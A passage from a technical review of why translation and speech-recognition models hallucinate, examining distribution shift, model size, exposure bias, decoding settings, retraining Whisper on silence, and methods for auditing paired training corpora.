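Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Wang and Sennrich (2020) measured its effect in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* by training German–English models only on medical text. Annotators found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of the models' translations of other medical sentences, but in 33% to 35% of their translations of software manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. The change of subject must account for the difference, because the models and their training data were the same in both tests.

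One model was given a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, and translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." That sentence is typical of medicine leaflets and correct there. Domain shift can therefore cause hallucination even without mismatched pairs in the training data, though the invented words still come from that data.

Speech models show a similar pattern. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept audio. Both hallucinated on 1.1% of English speeches from the European Parliament. On telephone conversations, the rate was 20.6% for Qwen-2-Audio and 15.8% for Voxtral-3B. An automatic rule identified the hallucinations by adding word error rate to a score for differences in meaning. The researchers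 had tuned the rule on parliamentary speech, where it found fewer than half of the hallucinations but was almost always right about those it flagged. On noisy calls it may also flag ordinary mishearings, so the real gap between the two kinds of speech could be smaller.

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, made the widest comparison, with 20 speech recognisers and up to 1,000 clips from each of more than a dozen test sets. They asked the language model GPT-4o mini to compare each output with the correct transcript and decide whether it contained a hallucination. The hallucination error rate is the share of clips for which it did. To measure shift, they compared each test set with LibriSpeech, the collection of audiobook readings:

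$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_l^{s}] - \mathbb{E}[h_l^{t}] \right\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_l^s$ and $h_l^t$ are a network's internal vectors at layer $l$ for LibriSpeech and for the other test set. A large value means that the average recording in one set looks very different to the network from the average recording in the other.

The increase in hallucination relative to LibriSpeech correlated strongly with this measure, at 0.91. But WER rose with shift almost as closely, so the harder test sets produced more errors of every kind. Most of these models also weren't trained on LibriSpeech. Whisper was trained on web audio, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure how far a test set is from that audio. The correlation shows that models hallucinate more as speech becomes less like a clearly read audiobook, but it doesn't show that they hallucinate more as speech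 becomes less like their training data.

GPT-4o mini's judgements are a further weakness. On difficult outputs, they agreed with a human annotator's 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Its instructions also counted "meaningful contradictions" as hallucinations, a definition that includes some mishearings. For example, when a patient said "probably I, I had asthma", one recogniser wrote "What about Erasmus?" Both the human and GPT-4o mini called this a hallucination, though the two phrases sound somewhat alike.

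Shift and mismatched pairs probably contribute to hallucination together in web-trained recognisers, since the transcripts that Frieske and Shi planted did far more harm on difficult speech than on clear speech.

### Architecture and size

The table gives the hallucination error rates that Atwany and colleagues measured for some of their models, with WER in brackets. The WERs for air traffic control are too high because writing "23" counts as an error when the correct transcript has "two three".

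| Model | Audiobooks | Medical consultations | Meetings | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.3% (2.2%) | 4.5% (19.2%) | 10.1% (23.4%) | 17.6% (65.3%) |
| Whisper medium | 0.4% (3.1%) | 6.2% (20.6%) | 12.2% (23.2%) | 18.2% (65.6%) |
| Whisper tiny | 1.7% (7.6%) | 16.8% (32.8%) | 26.3% (40.3%) | 63.9% (110.3%) |
| SeamlessM4T large | 0.5% (3.4%) | 27.4% (44.5%) | 46.2% (63.7%) | 62.3% (76.6%) |
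| Qwen2-Audio | 0.7% (2.0%) | 22.8% (25.5%) | 14.9% (35.7%) | 35.7% (44.8%) |
| HuBERT large | 0.1% (2.2%) | 12.0% (32.2%) | 29.5% (44.4%) | 11.0% (50.0%) |

HuBERT and wav2vec2 are encoder-only models, so they have no decoder to continue a sentence from its earlier words. Atwany and colleagues found that these two models often had the fewest hallucinations relative to their total errors, and suggest that the design or its training makes them less prone to hallucinate. The advantage is less consistent in absolute terms. HuBERT hallucinated less than Whisper large-v3 on air traffic control speech but almost three times as often on meetings, where GPT-4o mini probably misclassified some of HuBERT's garbled words as hallucinations.

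The comparison cannot show whether architecture or data made the difference, because models from different families differ in several ways at once. HuBERT and wav2vec2 were trained first on untranscribed audio (self-supervised training) and then on recordings of people reading known sentences aloud, so their transcripts were also cleaner than Whisper's. SeamlessM4T has an encoder and decoder like Whisper's but was trained on different data, in different languages and for more tasks. A fair test would require training two architectures on the same data, or one architecture on two corpora, as Ngo and colleagues did with their six versions of the OLMoASR data.

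The effect of model size is easier to isolate, because Whisper tiny and Whisper medium were trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio. The tiny model hallucinated almost three times as often as the medium model on medical consultations and more than three times as often on air traffic control audio. Given the same training data, a model that recognizes speech better hallucinates less. The gains beyond the medium size were small.

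That ranking does not carry over to audio without speech. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 95% of a collection of city sounds, compared with 67% for Whisper small. On another collection of sounds, the small model did worse, with 82% against 75%. The larger model also had different training data, most of it transcribed by large-v2, so its size may not explain the differences. A developer who chose a model by its results on speech could end up with one that writes text for traffic noise more often.

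An encoder-decoder design isn't necessary for hallucination either. Parakeet is a transducer, which moves forward through the audio as it writes, and it hallucinated about as often as Canary-1B in the earnings calls. The phrases it hallucinated were mostly short and familiar. Architecture may therefore affect what a model hallucinates more than whether it hallucinates. This fits Bell's observation that bad pairs make some designs drop words and others insert them.

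Guerreiro and colleagues tested multilingual translation models by introducing small errors into the source text. For languages with little or moderate training data, SMaLL100, a 330-million-parameter model, hallucinated less often than M2M-100, the 12-billion-parameter model used as its teacher. The difference could come from SMaLL100's shallower decoder, which should make it rely more on the encoder, or from its training on equal numbers of pairs for every language direction.

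### Exposure bias

During training, a decoder predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it predicts from the words it has already generated. This mismatch, called exposure bias, can leave the decoder unable to recover from a mistake.

To test its effect, Wang and Sennrich trained their medical translation models further with minimum risk training. For each source $x$ in the training data, the model writes several candidate translations $\tilde{y}$, and training lowers the average of their scores:

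$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x; \theta)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\Delta$ is one minus a version of BLEU, so it is small when a candidate resembles the correct translation $y$. The model is now trained on sentences it generated. With four candidates per source, hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. Quality on medical text hardly changed.

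To see how the models reached their errors, the researchers also measured the probability that a model gave to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar sources, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so one wrong opening could lead to a completely invented translation. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favour of the correct translation.

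This is good evidence that exposure bias contributes, but about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. The experiment may also overstate the role of exposure bias, because minimum risk training reduces the influence of mismatched pairs too. If a training target is unrelated to its source, all four candidates score about equally badly against it, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Ordinary training would instead push the model towards the wrong target. Wang and Sennrich did not count the mismatched pairs in their medical corpus, so the size of this effect is unknown.

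Exposure bias is compatible with the data explanation. It describes how a model continues after it makes an error, while training on mismatched or over-repeated targets can both cause the first error and teach the model a familiar sentence to continue with. A model with exposure bias could hallucinate on a strange enough input even if its training data were perfectly clean.

### Search settings, chance and carried-over text

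How often a trained model hallucinates can depend on how software chooses its output. In one of Wang and Sennrich's models, hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects rose from 27% with a single candidate to 33% with a beam of four and 39% with a beam of 50. Minimum risk training lowered these rates to 24%, 26% and 32%. Ott and colleagues found that wider beams also produced more copied sentences.

Many hallucinations can also be corrected by having the model try again. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 German–English translations that a detector had flagged for low confidence. They had the model produce ten alternatives for each while randomly switching off parts of the network, then used a quality-scoring program to pick the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by two thirds. The researchers attribute most hallucinations to bad luck during generation,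 since the model could usually produce a good translation. Wholly unrelated outputs were the hardest to correct, which they see as a sign that those come more directly from the training data.

Whisper's hallucinations in the interviews changed between runs even though Koenecke and colleagues left the temperature at zero, which should make the output almost fixed. They suspect that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling, but its fallback to higher temperatures is a simpler explanation for the changes. If the fallback is the cause, the higher temperature affects which hallucination appears, but only after the model has failed to produce a confident transcript.

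When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, only 12 still led to hallucinations. Chance cannot explain this, since 125 of the clips had led to hallucinations in both earlier runs. The researchers credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. Those updates may have changed only the software around the model, so we cannot treat the improvement as evidence about training data.

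Text carried over from the previous window may also cause hallucinations, and it probably prolonged the sign-offs in the Amharic news broadcast. It cannot explain most hallucinations in the interviews, because the clips averaged ten seconds and the researchers submitted each one separately. Most of the earnings-call clips were even shorter.

A search setting can also affect the next model's training data. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared small models trained on a larger model's randomly sampled translations with others trained on its most likely ones. For output in languages with little data, the sampled translations may have led to fewer hallucinations, though the paper reports this only tentatively. Sampling gives more varied targets, whose errors are less likely to reinforce one another.

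These settings all act on probabilities that the model learned in training. They can make a bad phrase more or less likely to appear in the output, but they don't explain how it became probable.

### Inside the models

A common view is that a hallucinating decoder stops using the source and generates text from the language patterns it has learned. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in an English–Chinese model. They misspelled words, changed capitalization or inserted a word in 50,000 source sentences, and collected about 2,200 cases in which the change turned a reasonable translation into an unrelated one.

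They then used a method that traces each predicted word back to the words that influenced it. The influence of the source words and of the translation so far must add up to one:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1,$$

where $R_t(x_i)$ is the contribution of source word $i$ to the word at position $t$. If the model were ignoring the source, the first sum would fall. Instead it was slightly higher for hallucinations, by about 0.1. What changed was the pattern. A few source words had most of the influence, and they stayed the same from one output word to the next, as though the model were stuck in one place.

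Waldendorf and colleagues show something similar in Voxtral-3B. One of its attention heads (parts of the network that select which inputs to use) moved steadily through the recording during a correct transcription but stayed near the beginning during a hallucination. Classifiers trained on such patterns detected hallucinations in parliamentary speech better than measures of the model's confidence, but on telephone calls the confidence measures worked about as well or better.

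These findings describe what happens during a hallucination, but not why the model gets stuck. Bad pairs, unfamiliar input or a small network might all lead to the same pattern. The findings also complicate the view that the decoder acts as a pure language model, since the source still influences the output even when the two are unrelated.

The work on Whisper's encoder by Aparin and colleagues has the same limits. They sorted non-speech clips by whether Whisper's own silence check suppressed the output, and counted output that passed the check as hallucination. A linear rule applied to the encoder's vectors separated the two groups fairly well. For large-v3, its score averaged 0.77 across the layers, and 0.80 with the sparse features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both groups contained only non-speech audio, so it was wrong to infer earlier that the encoder can distinguish such audio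 from speech. The result shows that the encoder's response to a sound partly predicts whether the decoder will produce text for it.

The steering that cut large-v3's hallucination rate to 27% also raised its WER, from 2.1% to 3.7% on clearly read English and from 4.0% to 7.6% on more difficult readings. The slight rise mentioned earlier applies to a milder version, which steered only the last layer and left the hallucination rate at 29%. In Chinese, the stronger version raised the share of wrong characters on one test from 9% to 60%. Aparin and colleagues think this is partly because the sparse autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech.

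They attribute Whisper's hallucinations to uncurated training data that pair silence, noise or music with arbitrary text. They may well be right, but they did not test this by changing the training data. Their experiment shows that changing the encoder's signals can suppress the hallucinations. Another team suppressed them by adjusting a few attention heads in the decoder. Training on mismatched pairs would cause hallucinations by changing the network itself, so finding a mechanism inside the model neither confirms nor rules out the data explanation.

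## Retraining recognisers on filtered transcripts, silence and spoken phrases

Developers who can't correct Whisper's original corpus can train a new model on transcripts Whisper generates, or train Whisper further on their own examples. Either way, they must decide whether to delete recordings for which Whisper invents text or keep them and pair them with empty transcripts.

### Checking pseudo-labels against human transcripts

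Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, trained a smaller, faster version of Whisper large-v2 on the larger model's transcripts. They used about 21,000 hours of speech from nine public datasets that already had transcripts. Large-v2 transcribed every clip again, and the team discarded a clip if the word error rate (WER) between the new transcript and the original exceeded 10%. This filter removes a ten-word clip if large-v2 adds a six-word sentence to it, but would keep a 20-word clip in which the only error is one invented word.

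To choose the limit, the team trained a series of models for 10,000 steps each. Without a filter, the average WER on their validation sets was 13.4%. Removing only the worst 6.2% of clips lowered it to 12.1%, and the 10% limit, which removed 45.4% of clips, lowered it to 11.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from removing a small share of very bad pseudo-labels. These tests measured only WER, so they don't show whether the filter reduced hallucination.

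The evidence on hallucination comes from comparing the finished models with their teachers on long recordings. The team also counted repeated five-word sequences in the transcripts as a sign of looping.

| Model | Repeated sequences | Inserted words | Substituted words | Deleted words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 23,792 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 11.7% |
| Its distilled version | 18,503 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
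| Whisper medium (English) | 23,549 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 12.3% |
| Its distilled version | 18,918 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The version distilled from large-v2 inserted about a third fewer words and repeated 22% fewer sequences, but it substituted more words, so its WER barely changed. Some of the repeated sequences are probably phrases that speakers actually repeated, in which case looping fell by more than 22%.

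The filter may not be what reduced the looping. The distilled models also have only two decoder layers, compared with 32 in large-v2, and were trained on curated datasets. Gandhi and colleagues report no insertion counts for a model trained without the filter. The shallow decoder alone seems unlikely to explain the reduction, because large-v3-turbo, which has only four decoder layers, looped on 4.7% of clips in a multilingual test by Zolkepli, compared with 0.9% for large-v3. Unfiltered distillation also made translation models loop more, so the filter may well have helped.

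### Deleting known phrases

Most web audio has no reliable transcript to check pseudo-labels against, so Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Granary*, looked for signs of hallucination in the pseudo-labels themselves. They transcribed speech in 25 European languages with Whisper large-v3, using a speech detector to find the parts where somebody was talking. They then discarded any clip whose transcript contained repeated word sequences, suspiciously long words or a phrase from a list of common hallucinations. They also removed clips in the wrong language and clips with too many or too few characters for their length. About 643,000 of the 1.06 million hours remained.

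The phrase lists include a French subtitling credit for Radio-Canada, which hardly anyone says aloud, but also "Thank you very much", which people say all the time. It appears twice in a parliamentary transcript that Koluguri and colleagues print as an example of good output. They do not say whether the filter removes a clip only when a listed phrase is the whole transcript. If it also removes clips whose transcripts contain other words, it must delete a good deal of correct speech.

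In English, a model trained on 14,000 hours of Granary's parliamentary data had an average WER of 12.6%, compared with 12.7% for a model trained on 23,500 hours from an earlier filtered version of the same collection. With the stricter pipeline, a model evidently needs less data to reach about the same WER, but the two datasets differ in their transcripts as well as their filters, and the researchers did not test either model on silence.

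### The objection to filtering

Zolkepli argues that both filters remove the examples that would be most useful to a student model. If Whisper, the teacher, transcribes music as "thank you for watching", the filter deletes the clip. The student is then never trained on that music paired with an empty transcript, so it can't learn from it to output nothing. He concludes that the student inherits the teacher's tendency to produce such phrases even though its training data contain no examples of it.

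He also searched several collections for clips where large-v3 repeated a token at least six times in a row, or wrote words even though a speech detector found no speech. In AudioSet, a collection of sounds from YouTube, 54.7% of clips qualified. The figure was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but is cut into segments of speech, and 0.01% in the clean part of People's Speech. These percentages depend heavily on how much speechless audio each collection contains, so they are not hallucination rates for different kinds of recording, but they support his point that a corpus cut into segments of speech offers few examples of silence.

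The objection is only partly right. Deleting sign-offs paired with silence helps if some silent clips with empty targets remain, because empty targets then make up a larger share of the targets for silence. But if the filters delete every clip without speech, the mixture formula gives no prediction for silence. The model must then extrapolate from speech, where the correct transcript always contains words.

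Distil-Whisper can also inherit Whisper's behaviour more directly, because its encoder is an exact copy of Whisper's, its decoder layers start as copies, and it is trained to match Whisper's probabilities for each token. Zolkepli's benchmark did not include Distil-Whisper or any model trained on Granary, so it does not show whether they inherited the tendency to output text during silence.

### Silence in Canary's training data

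NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, trained mainly on Granary, already included part of the remedy, since its training data contained 36,000 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. Sekoyan and colleagues took this audio from clips that Granary's pipeline had filtered out. They gave the clips random combinations of input and output language so that the model would learn to write nothing whichever languages a user selected. They don't explain how they confirmed that nobody speaks in these clips. If the phrase filter had removed a clip in which someone really says "thank you very much", pairing it with an empty transcript would create a new mismatched pair.

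The model card for NVIDIA's *Canary 1B v2* reports a disappointing 134.7 hallucinated characters per minute on 48 hours of music and noise. Whisper large-v3 produced 114.8 on the same kind of test, and the first Canary, whose training included only 300 hours of non-speech audio, produced 70.8.

The order of training may explain this. The first Canary received its non-speech audio in the last stage. Canary-1B-v2 finished with 10,000 steps on four groups of speech data, and Sekoyan and colleagues don't mention any silence in them, so the model may have partly forgotten what it had learned from silence earlier. It also covers 25 languages instead of four and was trained mostly on Whisper's transcripts. Without a version trained without silence for comparison, nobody can tell whether the 36,000 hours helped.

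The evidence from the first Canary is also weaker than it looked earlier. Puvvada and colleagues added the non-speech audio in a second stage that lasted 75,000 steps. Their comparison model had probably completed only the first stage, so some of the 26% reduction could come from the extra training.

### Retraining a few attention heads

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper itself on silence but changed only a small part of it. They first ran large-v3 on 8,732 clips of city sounds, each up to four seconds long, and counted any output as a hallucination. The model produced output for 99.97% of the clips. The output was just "so" for 55% of them and longer than five tokens for 742.

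The team then looked for the parts of the decoder that caused the hallucinations. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, which determine how the next token depends on the earlier ones. Disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the hallucination rate to 24.1%, so these three accounted for over 75% of the hallucinations. It also raised WER from 2.1% to 3.6% on clearly read English and from 4.1% to 6.0% on more difficult readings.

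"Three of 20 heads" makes the effect sound more concentrated than it is. The decoder has 32 layers, and the team later retrained the three heads in every layer, for a total of 96 of 640 heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have no built-in connection, and a different selection might work better. Wang and colleagues also describe the 12 heads whose removal raised the hallucination rate as robust to noise. But the rate started at 99.97%, so removal could add hallucinations on only about three clips, too few to support that description.

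Their retraining result is more useful. They froze the rest of the model and trained the three heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty targets. After five passes through the data, the hallucination rate had fallen by 84% to 15.5%, while WER had risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91, which shows that the improvement was not limited to outputs of the word "so".

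Training the entire decoder on the same audio for three passes cut the hallucination rate to 0.01% but raised WER to 100%, the score of a model that outputs nothing. Restricting training to a few heads prevented this collapse. However, the team tested recognition only on English audiobooks. They did not check whether the model could still transcribe other languages or a short spoken phrase such as "thank you".

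### A benchmark for silence and speech

Zolkepli designed his benchmark to detect models that hallucinate less but also fail to transcribe real speech. It has 11,852 clips in eight groups. Three groups contain no speech, and the others include noisy speech, Malaysian conversation, audiobooks and words repeated a known number of times. He added recordings of phrases that Whisper often invents, real recordings on which it had failed, and 20 sentences in each of 58 languages from FLEURS, a collection of read speech.

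The models always took the most likely token, with no retries at a higher temperature, so the rates are for the models alone rather than OpenAI's complete transcription program. The table includes a version of large-v3-turbo that Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, had trained on Malay speech and non-speech audio.

| Test | Clips | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3-turbo | Malay version of turbo |
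|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over near-silence | 42 | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over music | 600 | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words over other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Transcribed a spoken phrase | 6,267 | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% |

If a lone full stop counts as output, both OpenAI models wrote something for every clip in the first three rows, and large-v3's rate on near-silence rises from 62% to 100%. The first row is imprecise because each clip changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may contain singing.

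The Malay model produced by far the least text on silence, but it transcribed far fewer of the spoken phrases than turbo did. It also produced nothing for 58% of the clips in which a word is repeated. Zolkepli infers that training on silence had made the model less likely to produce any text, instead of teaching it to distinguish silence from speech.

The missing repetitions support that reading, but the phrase test is weaker evidence. About 92% of the phrase recordings are in languages other than English, 83 languages in all, and this model had specialised in Malay. Mesolitica's other model, based on large-v2, still wrote words for 76% of the non-speech sounds, yet it transcribed even fewer phrases, 31.3% against 63.6% for large-v2. Specialising in one language can evidently make a model miss these phrases even if it still writes words for most non-speech sounds.

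### Teaching the phrases as real speech

Zolkepli proposes training on both silence and speech containing the phrases that Whisper hallucinates during silence. The model should learn to output nothing for music but still transcribe "thanks for watching" when someone says it.

His combined phrase list, which includes Granary's filter lists, has 40,891 entries in 100 languages. He kept the 3,882 that had appeared at least twice, which are typically two words long. Text-to-speech systems read these phrases aloud, and a recording entered the collection only if Whisper large-v3 recognised the phrase well enough. That left 29,112 recordings, 22,845 for training and the rest for testing.

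He then trained large-v3 further on two mixtures that differ only in whether they include the phrase recordings.

| Training clips | With recordings | Without recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, music and noise, with empty targets | 27,868 | 27,868 |
| Malay speech | 5,801 | 5,801 |
| Repeated words | 2,514 | 2,514 |
| Synthetic recordings of listed phrases | 22,845 | 0 |
| Share of empty targets | 47% | 77% |

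He tried 33 training settings on each mixture, which gave 33 matched pairs of models. Three settings updated all the weights, and the other 30 used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and used 16,000 clips.

The hallucination test used the 4,421 real recordings in which a detector found no speech. In 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained with the phrase recordings produced words for fewer of these speechless recordings than the other model did, with a median difference of 11.8 percentage points. It also transcribed more of the spoken phrases in 32 pairs, with a median gain of 18.6 points. The median difference in word error rate on English audiobooks was zero.

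The results are consistent across settings, but the 33 experiments are not independent, because all the runs used the same clips and random seed. One of the 31 favourable pairs is also weak evidence, because training without the recordings had failed and left a model with a WER of 98.5%.

### The best run and its costs

Zolkepli's preferred model output words for one of the 42 near-silent clips, compared with 26 for the original model. The table compares the preferred model with the model trained without recordings under the same settings. The last column gives the FLEURS character error rate, which is calculated like WER but on characters.

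| Model | Words over real speechless recordings | Spoken phrases transcribed | WER, English audiobooks | Character errors, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Preferred run, with recordings | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Same settings, without recordings | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Another run with recordings | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |

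The preferred run is one of the two exceptions among the 33 pairs, since its counterpart without recordings was much quieter. But the counterpart also missed nearly half of the spoken phrases and made far more errors in other languages. The two runs had exactly the same WER on audiobooks, so testing only in English would not have revealed the damage. Calm-Whisper could have similar undetected damage, since Wang and colleagues tested it only on English.

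Zolkepli says that nobody would deploy a model whose WER on the audiobooks exceeds 4%, but his preferred run slightly exceeds that limit. Among the runs that include recordings and meet the limit, the one in the last row wrote words over the fewest speechless recordings, but it still did so for 61.1% of them. That is a real improvement on 99.9%, but much less impressive than the headline figure.

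The loss of multilingual accuracy is more serious. The preferred run made about 30% more character errors on FLEURS than the original model, and all 66 fine-tuned models did worse than the original. Longer training might reverse this, but he has not tested that.

The gain on spoken phrases may also be limited to stock phrases in the artificial voices used for training, because the test recordings came from the same synthetic collection. The same models got worse on FLEURS, which contains ordinary sentences read by real people.

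The experiments also gave conflicting results about which parts of Whisper need retraining. In all 15 of Zolkepli's comparisons using the phrase recordings, LoRA worked better when it adapted the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers. He concludes that a model learns to stop in the feed-forward layers. But Wang and colleagues achieved their 84% reduction by training attention heads alone. Their data and training methods were different from his, and training can probably suppress the output in more than one place.

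### What else changed with the recordings

Removing the phrase recordings also raised the share of empty targets from 47% to 77% and cut nearly all the non-Malay speech. Any of these three changes could explain why the two mixtures gave different results.

The larger share of empty targets is a good explanation for the missed phrases, but not for the extra words over speechless recordings. When 77% of the training targets are empty, a model can become more likely to write nothing, whatever the audio. But a run without the phrase recordings used about 12,300 empty targets, compared with 7,600 in a run with them. If only that number mattered, the run without them should have written fewer extra words over speechless recordings, but it did so in only two of the 33 pairs.

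The lower number of character errors on FLEURS may be unrelated to the listed phrases. The recordings cover 83 languages, while the rest of the speech is mainly Malay. Ordinary sentences in those 83 languages might have preserved the model's accuracy just as well, or better.

Zolkepli acknowledges the change in empty targets but says it is the mechanism and not a confound, since the recordings are meant to counterbalance the silence. That defence undermines the case for the phrase list, because if the recordings work by balancing the silence, any speech could do the same, and there would be no need to collect 40,891 hallucinations first.

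A third mixture would settle this by replacing the 22,845 phrase recordings with equally short recordings of other sentences, in the same languages and synthetic voices. Empty targets would still make up 47%, so only the wording would differ. If the resulting models were just as quiet and accurate, the listed phrases would be unnecessary.

He could measure the effect of balance separately by keeping the phrase recordings and sampling the silent clips more often, until they made up 77% of the training examples. Both tests should use several random seeds and include phrases spoken by real people.

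### What a cure shows about the cause

In the earlier silence example, keeping one in ten of the empty targets left the best-fitting model with a 47% probability of writing nothing. Adding 900 silent clips with empty targets raises that to 91%, even though all 100 bad pairs are still there. A model trained on a corpus with no mismatched pairs and no silent clips might write "thank you" over silence because the phrase is common in speech. Adding the same 900 clips would teach that model to write nothing too.

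The remedy works whichever of the two problems the original corpus had, so the success of Calm-Whisper and Zolkepli's models does not show which one it was. The same is true of the success of steering Whisper's encoder.

The retraining experiments show that Whisper's encoder-decoder design does not force it to write text over noise. Wang and colleagues left the design unchanged and removed most of the invented text, with almost no loss of accuracy on English audiobooks. The original training failed to teach Whisper to write nothing over noise, but these experiments can't show whether wrong targets or missing examples caused that failure.

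Gandhi and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without their WER filter, which came close to isolating the effect of wrong targets. They did not run those models on audio without speech, which would have shown whether bad pseudo-labels made the student invent more text. Explaining Whisper's own hallucinations would still require the same comparison on a corpus used to train a recogniser from scratch.

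## How to audit a corpus of paired data

Comparing a model trained on only the good pairs with one trained on all the pairs requires finding the bad ones. In an audit, people examine a small random sample to estimate how common each fault is, and programs score every pair to find which ones are faulty.

| Step | Input | Calculation | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human sample | Random pairs from each source and language | Share of pairs with each fault | Any fault a person can recognise | Faults much rarer than 1 in 100 |
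| 2. Language identification | Both sides of each pair | Compare the most likely language of each | Text in a different language from the speech | Wrong text in the right language |
| 3. Repetition counts | All sources and targets | Number of different sources for each target, and the reverse | Credits, sign-offs, templates | Wrong targets that occur once |
| 4. Length | Word counts and durations | Words per minute, or ratio of the two lengths | Partial transcripts, a few words over long music | Wrong text of a plausible length |
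| 5. Forced alignment | Audio and transcript | Average log-probability of the best match in time | Unrelated text, late captions | Short additions to long clips |
| 6. Sentence similarity | Sentence and translation | Cosine between two vectors | Unrelated sentences | Changed names, dates and numbers |
| 7. Transcript comparison | Uploaded and machine transcripts | Word error rate (WER) | Unrelated and partial transcripts | Errors that both transcripts share |
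| 8. Entailment | Source text and target text | Probability that the source implies each target sentence | Unsupported facts | Facts that the checking model misjudges |
| 9. Phrase list | Targets and known hallucinations | Text matching | Known inventions | New inventions |
| 10. Source ranking | A model's error rate on each website or dataset, and its size | Sort by both, then inspect by hand | Large bad sources | Bad pairs scattered through good sources |

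Steps 5 to 8 and step 10 rely on models that make mistakes, so the auditor should finish by having people check two more samples, one of pairs the programs kept and one of pairs they rejected.

### Drawing and reading a sample

The auditor must first decide what counts as a fault. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) reports a listening check of 1,000 clips from TED talks. Of these, 922 were correctly aligned, 53 were off by a few milliseconds, 16 were off by more than a word, seven were completely misaligned, and two contained no English. The fault rate is 7.8% if every imperfection counts, 2.5% if the millisecond offsets are excluded, and 0.9% if only the completely misaligned clips and those without English count. An audit for hallucination should also record unsupported words separately from missing words, because missing words teach a model to omit speech.

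A sample gives a range, not an exact rate. If $\hat p$ is the share of bad pairs in a random sample of $n$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If 3 of 100 sampled pairs are mismatched, the 95% confidence interval for the corpus's mismatch rate is 1.0–8.5%, or 10,000 to 85,000 pairs in a corpus of a million. Finding 30 in a sample of 1,000 would narrow the interval to 2.1–4.3%. The size of the corpus barely affects these intervals, but they are only reliable if the clips come from many different recordings, because 100 clips from five videos mostly reflect the quality of those five.

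A random sample with no bad pairs can come from a corpus that contains many. If the true rate of bad pairs is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ pairs is $(1-p)^n$. With $n = 300$, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so a corpus of a million pairs could contain about 10,000 bad ones even if a sample of 300 has none. A sample can also miss a wrong target that is repeated across many pairs. In the experiment by Raunak and colleagues, each repeated wrong target made up about 0.55% of the training pairs. A random sample of 300 has a 19% chance of containing no copy of such a target, and a reader who saw it once would have no reason to think it was repeated.

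Rare types of input need their own samples. In the invented corpus described earlier, 1% of a million pairs were mismatched, but 3,000 of the 5,000 music recordings had text as their target. A random sample of 300 pairs would contain one or two music clips on average, and has a 22% chance of containing none. A separate sample of 100 music clips would contain about 60 mismatched pairs, which gives an interval of 50% to 69% for the mismatch rate in music. To estimate the rate for the whole corpus, the auditor weights each group's rate by its share of the pairs. Here, 0.5% × 60% + 99.5% × 0.7% is again 1%.

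A speech detector can find candidates for the music sample, but it will miss some clips and wrongly include others. If auditors have time for only one sample, they should choose clips without speech, because the main concern with speech recognisers is invented text over silence.

### What human audits have found

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known audit of web-crawled text. Its 51 volunteers checked about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language or paired corpora in five large collections. They marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. Checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours. The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the corpora, and fewer than half of the lines they checked were correct in 87.

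Three of the collections contain translation pairs. The table gives the share of correct pairs, first with every language counted equally and then with each language weighted by its size.

| Collection | Correct, equal weights | Correct, weighted by size | Languages under 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
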